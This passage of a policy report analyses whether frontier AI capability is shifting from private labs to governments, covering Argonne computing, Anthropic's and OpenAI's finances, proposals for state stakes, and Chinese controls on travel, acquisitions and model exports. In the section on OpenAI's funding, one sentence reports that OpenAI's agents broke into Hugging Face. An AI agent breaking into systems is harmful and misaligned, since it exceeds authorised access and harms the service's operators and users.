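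CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organizations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for researchers and students, so that private money would not just give the largest users more capacity. It also suggested letting groups of smaller institutions reserve time together. These terms would widen access, but the state would control a frontier-scale cluster only if it had the right to use the whole machine when necessary.

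### Where this signpost stands

Government control of AI supercomputers has reached "routine" on the five-step scale, its highest step so far. This is weak evidence of a shift, because governments have bought scientific computers for decades and would keep buying them even if firms held the frontier permanently. Private data centers on federal land count toward the grade only if their leases give officials a say over the chips.

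A government-controlled machine with 100,000 modern AI chips would be better evidence. If the chance of one opening by the end of 2028 were 60 percent with a shift to states and 30 percent without that shift, its opening would raise the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

The next event to watch is Argonne's agreement with its investors, which has no public date. The Energy Department will control a frontier-scale cluster if the agreement lets it displace other users and run a national project on the whole machine. If it only gets reserved hours, it will be a large customer of a data center on its own land.

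## Private funding and state financing

Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI, and the Energy Department is even asking them to finance its planned machine at Argonne. A lab must train new models constantly to keep its customers, and it reserves chips years before it knows what those models will earn, so it needs outside capital almost every year. If investors withdrew, a government might be the only organization willing and able to pay for the next training run.

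A failing lab could survive without the state, though. A richer company could buy it, or it could stop training and live on revenue from its existing customers for a while. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, so both would have a reason to protect their investment. Financial stress at a lab is a sign of a shift to the state only if private buyers also stay away.

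### Four measures of stress

Outsiders can watch for four signs of trouble in private funding. The first is a funding round that fails because too few investors want a lab's new shares, or a "down round," in which investors buy only at a lower valuation than last time. The others are tenants canceling data-center leases, lenders demanding higher interest, and a lab spending cash faster than it raises more.

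| Measure | Sign of serious stress | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | Too few buyers, or a lower valuation than before | OpenAI missed its target but raised its valuation, and Anthropic completed a record share sale |
| Data-center leases | Large tenants cancel | Unclear, though investors fear a slowdown in building |
| Borrowing costs | Lenders refuse, or charge more than builders can pay | Rising, but builders still find money |
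| Cash burn | A lab has less than a year's cash | Anthropic has several years' worth, and OpenAI's cash balance is not public |

Canceled leases are the hardest to track because tenants rarely announce them, and a cancellation doesn't always mean that a company is spending less. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, but the company's total spending on data centers kept rising.

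### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on October 26, 2026. The prospectus is better evidence than a leaked figure because investors can sue over false statements in it. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, so third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion.

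The prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and the company had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Its operating loss, from running the business, was $693 million. It made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

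Tully calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that Anthropic earned $2.08 from customers for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was about $3.45 billion for the half-year. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs analysts still don't expect a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. One likely reason is that Anthropic has begun buying chips for some data centers instead of renting everything.

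Anthropic's computing contracts put it at risk because it would still owe most of the money if demand for Claude stopped growing. Tully counts $630 billion of these contracts, and Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that, or about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, which includes agreements that depend on conditions such as delivery.

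### The November share offering

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion. The banks running it then bought extra shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, more than any earlier public offering. A separate private placement added $26 billion. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* puts the combined total at $119.5 billion and reports that investors had ordered more than $500 billion of shares. Those orders overstate real demand, because investors often ask for more shares than they expect to get in a popular offering.

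The founders sold more than 23 million of the shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, which leaves roughly $117 billion for the company before fees. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments before the offering at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $131 billion. Adding the new money would bring the total to about $239 billion on Tully's figure or $248 billion on Mowshowitz's. If the $441 billion of unavoidable payments were spread evenly over ten years, either total would cover more than five years of them without any revenue.

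Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, but by November 24 they had closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Facebook also fell below its offer price, on its second day of trading in 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, but if the fall continued, it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the next $100 billion, and employees paid partly in shares would have less reason to stay.

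Some of the money in the private placement came from Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD, which sell chips or computing capacity and may get part of their investment back as sales. Critics call this circular financing. An investment from a supplier is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than one from a pension fund, which gains nothing if Anthropic buys more chips. The public offering is therefore better evidence, and it was also much larger.

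### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It postponed its share offering after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and tried to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI scaled back the plan as AI shares fell. The round later reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion is below OpenAI's target but still about 47 percent above the $852 billion at which it raised $122 billion in March.

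OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, 50% more than in the second quarter. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation. The figures come from what the company told investors and are less reliable than those in a prospectus.

At that rate, $15 billion would cover about four months of losses. The $122 billion from March would cover almost three years if OpenAI received all of it in cash and its losses stopped growing. These are rough estimates, because an operating loss differs from the cash a company spends. OpenAI probably doesn't need a rescue soon, but it still depends on continued funding from investors.

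### The companies building the data centers

The labs also depend on the money of the companies that rent them computing capacity. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after first-quarter earnings. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

Much of the building relies on debt, and investors had become nervous about it by October. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes higher borrowing costs and a global sell-off in technology shares, but also two very large financings. Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX agreed to lease AI chips and servers in a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo. A long lease like this works much like a loan, because the company has to keep paying for chips that lose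 value quickly. If the annual rate on $40 billion of financing rises by two percentage points, the company pays $800 million more a year.

None of the four measures shows a collapse. Money became scarcer and more expensive in the autumn of 2026, but a frontier lab still completed the largest share offering in history while the market was falling.

### Forms of state money

A government could support a lab through any of four forms of finance, which differ in what the public risks and what it gets in return.

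| Form | What the government does | What it risks | What it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy model use or computing time for years | Paying for more than it needs | Access |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot | The unpaid part of the loan | Perhaps a claim on the chips |
| Equity | Buys shares, or takes them in exchange for grants | A fall in the share price | A share of the gains, and sometimes votes |
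| Rescue | Supplies money when private investors will not | Possibly everything it puts in | Whatever it can negotiate, including weights |

A government's commitment to buy from a lab can help the lab by more than the value of the contract, because banks lend more readily to a company with a government customer. A loan guarantee costs the government little unless the borrower defaults. If the borrower did default and the government took over the data center that secured the loan, it would own a large computing cluster without having requisitioned one. If the government rescued a failing lab, it could ask for almost any terms, since the lab would have no other offer.

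### The backstop that OpenAI withdrew

At a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps a federal "backstop" to help finance its chips. She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let the company borrow a larger share of the chips' price. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

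David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He said that the United States had at least five frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. No such guarantee has been made public since.

OpenAI was still seeking some public money. In late October 2025 it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. Altman also acknowledged talks about guarantees for chip factories, and suggested that governments might build and own a strategic reserve of computing power. Such a reserve would do much more to give a state its own capability than guaranteeing OpenAI's debts would.

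### Intel, the labs and the Sanders bill

In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, then days later proposed to him that the government take a stake in the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid $8.9 billion for the stake, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and received a right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

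The stake has been an excellent investment so far. Mint put its value at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion.

Trump said on June 5, 2026, that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, Buntz reports. Senior officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for the plan. Altman proposed 5 percent stakes in July, and Trump was reported in October as saying he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, no American government stake in either lab was publicly known.

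On October 18, Anthropic announced a private alternative, committing 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Its board can add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If the company reached twice the baseline value, the fund could hold 9 percent. The fund belongs to Anthropic, so the government would get neither the money nor any shareholder votes.

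Trump told CNBC on November 23 that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading, CBS News reports. Semafor later reported that he was still considering one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company that paid with new shares would have to double its share count to give the public half ownership. At November 2026 valuations, half of Anthropic and OpenAI together would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Their shareholders would probably challenge the tax as an unconstitutional taking. The bill has not become law, and if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

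Some foreign governments have already invested in AI labs. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, and a group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round. Chinese state investors have also invested in Chinese labs. There is no public evidence that the Emirati investors received model weights as part of their deals.

### What a shareholding changes

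A nonvoting stake entitles the government to dividends and to the proceeds if it sells. A voting stake also lets it vote on directors and mergers. At Anthropic, a government with 5 percent of the ordinary votes might have little more influence than one with none, because, according to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

The golden share that the US government took in US Steel in 2025 pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. A similar share in an AI lab could include a veto over selling the company to foreigners, moving its model weights overseas or releasing a dangerous model.

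An ordinary stake could even make officials less willing to use the control they have. Suppose a public fund owned 5 percent of Anthropic when the company was worth $1.5 trillion. If an order to withdraw a model cut the share price by a fifth, the fund's stake would lose $15 billion in value. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects more broadly that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. Officials might go easier on those companies than on their competitors.

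Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks foreign customers would stop trusting a lab partly owned by the US government, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. Some probably would, but a nonvoting stake would add little to the risk they already face of losing access to American models. The June export directive cut foreign customers off from two of Anthropic's models overnight, and it had nothing to do with ownership.

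### The cost of replacing private capital

Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Congress oversees about $200 billion a year in research and development spending, across medicine, weapons, space and all other fields. The four technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 3.6 times that amount.

A government would not have to replace all the private money, since much of it serves ordinary cloud customers and the existing machines would still be usable after a crash. Keeping one lab running would cost much less. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter, annualized, is about $44 billion. That is more than a fifth of the federal research budget and over 90 times what the Senate's draft would give the Genesis Mission in fiscal 2027. If a state-funded OpenAI also stopped charging its customers,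 the annual cost would rise to about $84 billion.

Congress can find such sums in an emergency. In 2008, it authorized $700 billion to support the financial system, about as much as the four companies plan to spend this year. But legislators feared that if the banks collapsed, the whole economy would too, and the government got most of the money back. That case would be harder to make for a lab whose customers could switch to a competitor.

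### Public laboratories or private competition

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They argue that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while open models only slightly behind it are free. A company selling frontier models might therefore never make a profit, even if millions of people find its products useful. They would split each company, moving its researchers into something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight and running its data centers as regulated public utilities.

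The paper's financial argument now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. The paper appeared in August 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue growing much faster than computing costs. Its argument about public value does not depend on either company's finances, because a service can be worth keeping even if its owner loses money, as with government-run public libraries.

Pay is a more serious problem for the plan. Schneier and Sanders would match salaries to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. If a general crash had ruined every lab, researchers would have few better offers, and many might stay. If only one lab had failed, competitors could hire its best researchers within weeks, leaving the government with an aging model and a staff less able to replace it.

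The government could instead buy only some of a bankrupt lab's assets, at a fraction of the cost of running the lab. The lab would normally sell its assets under court supervision, and these could include its model weights. The government could bid for the weights, or use its powers over foreign investment to block a foreign buyer. A successful bid would give it a recent model, but not the means to build the next one.

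In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalization and minority government stakes. He considers them versions of the same mistake, letting officials choose which firms, technical approaches and uses deserve support. He argues that companies find out what works by competing, and that some of them have to fail. He also worries about freedom of speech, because AI systems answer questions about politics. He would address AI's social harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

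The way the government acquired its Intel stake supports his worry about political favor. His argument about competition is strongest while investors are willing to finance several labs, as they were in November 2026. It is weaker in the case Schneier and Sanders describe, where the private companies have already failed, although Sacks's point about other labs taking their place would still apply if even two or three survived. A public lab could also operate alongside private competitors. But it could rely on taxpayers while they had to make a profit, so Congress would need to limit what it could sell.

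### Where this signpost stands

State shareholding in American frontier labs is graded "threatened" on the five-step scale, its highest grade so far, because the president has said he might take stakes. Federal rescue of a lab is graded "latent" and has never been graded higher. The government's purchase of Intel shares doesn't count toward either grade because Intel is a supplier, not a lab.

A small nonvoting government stake in a frontier lab would be weak evidence of a shift from private firms to states. If the chance of the government taking such a stake by the end of 2028 were 50 percent with a shift and 40 percent without one, seeing it happen would raise the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 12 percent. A rescue that gave the government majority ownership of a lab would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of a rescue were 15 percent with a shift and 2 percent without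 one, seeing it happen would raise the probability from 10 percent to about 45 percent.

The next event to watch is OpenAI's public share offering, which the company does not plan before 2027. A successful sale at a valuation of $1.25 trillion or more would suggest that investors will keep funding frontier training. If OpenAI postponed the offering again and could raise private money only at a much lower valuation, a federal guarantee would probably be discussed again. The terms of that guarantee would show whether the government wanted to protect the lenders or acquire the machines.

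## State control over private AI laboratories in China

The Chinese government has long had several ways to steer private firms, and it could gain influence over a lab even if the lab were not short of money. A single intervention is therefore weaker evidence of a change than it would be in the United States. New kinds of intervention, and models that the state has built for itself, are clearer evidence.

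### How officials can steer a lab

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any firm with at least three party members, and company law requires the firm to accommodate it. In a private firm, the organization is supposed to promote party policy and obedience to the law, not to run the business. Alibaba and ByteDance have had party committees for years. DeepSeek and Moonshot very probably have party organizations too, given how many people they employ. There is no public evidence that a party committee decides what any lab trains.

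State bodies also buy very small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state entities, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. A similar investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries distribute news or video, so the state probably bought the stakes to control content. Any effect on the two companies' AI models is again an inference.

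Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has received a much larger amount of ordinary state investment. In March 2025 alone, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) in it. Chinese cities compete to attract promising companies, so these investments are poor evidence of a plan made in Beijing. The central government set up its own national AI investment fund, of about 60 billion yuan, in January 2025.

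Model registration gives officials a veto over public AI services inside China. All five labs in the table below have filed models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

Officials can also reward a lab with computing capacity or government business. According to The Cairo Review, China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases and leasing of computing services, and a national system for monitoring and dispatching them. Officials could use this system to favor an obedient lab, though there is no public case of them denying capacity to a disobedient one. Many city governments and state companies adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but the weights were public, so they did not need a contract with DeepSeek.

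The state's strongest power over private AI labs comes from the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Once the leadership has declared a mobilization, the state can requisition civilian property but must compensate the owner for losses. The US Congress let a roughly equivalent power lapse in 1953. Chinese officials have never publicly used the 2010 law to requisition an AI lab's property.

| Lab | On the public record | Reported from unnamed sources |
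|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Model filing | Travel approval for staff, pressure to train on Huawei chips, a visit from the internet regulator |
| Moonshot | Model filing | A visit from the internet regulator, approval for American investment |
| Zhipu | Model filing, shares held by city funds | Talks with officials about foreign access to models |
| Alibaba | Model filing, party committee, state stake in a media subsidiary | Travel approval for staff, talks about foreign access, instructions on Nvidia chips |
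| ByteDance | Model filing, party committee, state stake and board seat in a subsidiary | Talks about foreign access, instructions on Nvidia chips, approval for American investment |

### Travel limits

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and managers of state companies. In early 2025, officials reportedly advised AI founders and researchers at private firms not to visit the United States. According to press reports that March, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports.

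By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, government agencies told founders, researchers and executives at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

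Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the companies and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Other outlets' articles, such as The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, repeat the May report without confirming it. The accounts are consistent with one another, but nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

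If the reports are right, the Chinese state can now stop the people who can build the next model from leaving the country. Governments find this expertise the hardest part of frontier capability to acquire. But a travel ban cannot make researchers work for a ministry or work well. It may also backfire by prompting ambitious young engineers to leave before they become important enough for the ban to cover them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China might now be a "one way" journey.

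### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators began a review within weeks. In March 2026 they stopped two co-founders from leaving China. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase in April and ordered the parties to cancel it, although it had already closed.

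China claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed its product, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The article also cites a report that Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance would need government approval for American investment.

By June 12 Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that on August 11 Manus announced it would be independent again and that some users might lose their data. Even the state-owned China Daily called the reversal rare, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). A person briefed on the commission's thinking had earlier told the Financial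 Times that the order was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with Trump, because a finished deal was hard to undo. That account turned out to be wrong, or at least incomplete.

The outcome is well documented because the commission, Meta and Manus all acted publicly. The government prevented Meta, an American company, from keeping Manus, but did not take over Manus itself. Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so seizing it would not have given the state a frontier model.

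### Pressure to use Chinese chips

In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Trump later said that Beijing had refused to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Decoder, citing the research firm IDC, reports that Chinese chipmakers now have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips. American export controls also helped them by keeping better chips out.

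In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model, and the release slipped by months.

If the report is accurate, officials were willing to slow down DeepSeek, one of China's best labs, to help the country's chip industry. But they let the company change course when the experiment failed, which suggests that it does not simply take orders.

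### Limits on sending models abroad

China's main labs have mostly published their models' weights. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry held meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that Xi next recommended keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese leaders habitually insist on both aims even when they conflict.

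On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Companies would need a license to export the weights, source code or training methods of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the compute threshold, but that four have passed the parameter threshold. The ranking condition is vague enough to cover almost any successful model, because the draft does not name a ranking body.

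The draft would ban some exports outright. These include models trained on "core data," China's most sensitive legal category of data, and AI tools for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or defense systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Under China's draft export curbs, foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites, but a foreign government might not get the weights of the next Chinese model. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the Commerce Ministry excluded these apps and websites from the curbs, along with technology already in the public domain, and promised automatic licenses for some open-source exports. The American directive of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two models at all.

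Only the registration requirement is already in force. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users, or let a foreigner take control of its Chinese owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, stresses that registration is separate from the proposed licenses and is meant to inform officials and prevent risks. In this report's terms, it mainly provides visibility. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and interprets the rule on foreign control as a way to write the Manus decision into export law.

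Some labs have become more cautious since the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The timing suggests government influence but does not prove it. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, reports that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon have cyber abilities that could do real harm, and American labs have withheld models for the same reason.

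### Why the same event means less in China

Webster observes that the Chinese government already had the legal power to stop open releases, so its failure to use that power showed that officials were not worried enough to act. Using it for the first time would therefore show that their fears or aims had changed, not that they had gained a new power. In the United States, an unprecedented order can also show that the government has found a power that many lawyers doubted it had.

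The table applies the earlier likelihood ratios to China, starting from a 10 percent probability that the Chinese state will be the main holder of the country's frontier capability by the end of 2030. As before, the figures are illustrative.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance with a shift | Chance without one | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators keep requiring model filings | 99% | 98% | 10% |
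| An order cancels a foreign takeover of an AI company | 90% | 75% | 12% |
| Private researchers need approval to travel | 75% | 50% | 14% |
| Officials make a lab keep using chips that delay its model by six months | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| A lab must deposit its weights and training code on state machines | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Canceling the Manus deal is weak evidence that AI capability is moving to the Chinese state, because a government that wanted private Chinese labs to stay strong would also object to losing one to Meta. American officials block some foreign takeovers for similar reasons. The travel rules are somewhat better evidence because they apply to private firms a practice that China previously reserved mostly for the state sector and sensitive research. But a government that only wanted to keep its private labs supplied with talent might also impose them.

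An intervention that slows a lab down is more informative, because officials must want something else more than they want the lab to succeed. In DeepSeek's case they wanted a domestic chip industry, which is why the ratio in the table is only 2. If officials ordered a lab to hand over its weights and training code, there would be few explanations other than that they wanted to run or build the models without the firm.

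The Manus founders' exit ban, the canceled sale and the new registration rule on foreign control come from one dispute, so they count as one piece of evidence. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel limits were not necessarily connected to that dispute, so the limits may count as separate evidence. The absence of reported events is also weaker evidence in China than in the United States. A Chinese lab that objected to an order would be unlikely to publish a statement or sue, so outsiders cannot infer from a lab's silence that it received no order.

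### State laboratories and their models

If officials took over the private labs, they could draw on researchers who already work for the state. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public institute founded in 2020, publishes the Intern series of models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the state-owned phone company China Telecom have also trained large models.

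The Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1, released in July 2025, was competitive with the best open models on many scientific tasks. The laboratory built it by training Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, on about 5 trillion more tokens. By the formula used earlier, this took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Alibaba's original run. The public laboratory supplied about 15 percent of the total training compute, and Alibaba, a private company, supplied the rest. A larger successor followed in early 2026 with about 1 trillion parameters, half the draft's 2-trillion threshold. The four Chinese models that have passed the threshold came from Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot.

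State-owned China Telecom had the chips and staff to train a large model itself. In 2024 it published TeleChat2, a model with 115 billion parameters that it trained on 10 trillion tokens using Chinese chips. The training took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek, a private lab, released V3 a few months later, having trained it with less than half as much compute. V3 became one of the world's most widely used open models, while TeleChat2 attracted little attention abroad.

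State computing capacity is large but scattered. Since 2022 the government has been developing eight national computing hubs, mostly to move data processing to regions with cheap power. Phone companies, cloud firms and local governments own the machines in them. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that as much as 80 percent of newly built capacity was idle, partly because many centers were badly located or had unsuitable chips. Idle chips in different cities are hard to combine for one training run.

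Individual state supercomputers are less capable at AI work than their rankings suggest. LineShine leads the Top500, but that list ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain II, which opened in 2020 with about 4,000 Huawei chips, can perform about 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, it would need about 19 months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, gives for the largest Chinese training runs. Newer or classified machines may be much faster.

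Even those largest runs are only 4 percent of the biggest published estimate for 2025, so they would fail the one-tenth rule for a frontier-scale run. China's private labs have compensated with unusually efficient methods. The state institutes have less compute in one place and have not shown the same efficiency in general-purpose models, so they are probably at least a generation behind the private labs. The gap is smaller in science models.

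### Why Beijing might prefer steering to seizure

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government steers labs because seizing them would destroy much of what it needs. The best labs depend on researchers who can find other work, on commercial customers, and on freedom to experiment. Chinese policy documents accordingly emphasize pay, mobility and support for private firms. The essay predicts that Beijing will use tighter licensing, state partnerships and control over compute before it considers taking ownership. Beijing would consider harder measures, the essay argues, if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, a model caused a disaster, a crisis broke out over Taiwan, an American lab made a dangerous breakthrough, or Chinese labs moved too much of their computing abroad.

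DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips and the October draft's mild treatment of open models both fit this view. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it chose. Beijing has little need to buy the labs or send in its own managers if it can make this clear in a consultation paper.

Many American officials think these labs are already instruments of the state. On this view, private ownership matters little because the state can get whatever it asks for. Chinese law requires organizations to support intelligence work, and a lab that refused would have no independent court to protect it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying it had helped modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed this. In June 2025, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was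 supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records.

The procurement records are weaker evidence of state control than they seem, because a contractor can install DeepSeek's public weights for the army without telling DeepSeek. The US military could do the same. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts them with American labs that supply the Pentagon directly. The legal argument is stronger, but it establishes only that the state could make demands of the labs, not that it has done so.

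A reported investigation in September 2026 gives some evidence both for and against close state control of the labs. Anthropic had published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of misusing Claude, and alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their customers' conversations to Anthropic. The internet regulator then sent officials to both companies' offices to question executives, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* relays the claim that officials feared the loss of military and police information. If so, the security services or their contractors were probably using the two firms' products. But a government in close control of its labs would probably have known where the data was going before an American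 competitor reported it.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The best evidence would come from cases where a lab's needs conflict with what officials want. If labs kept winning exemptions from rules on chips, travel or publication once those rules started to hurt their models, that would support the steering view. If officials knowingly let a leading lab fall behind so that it could serve a state project, the labs would look much more like instruments of the state. DeepSeek's failed training runs are one such case and point toward steering, but the account comes from a single report.

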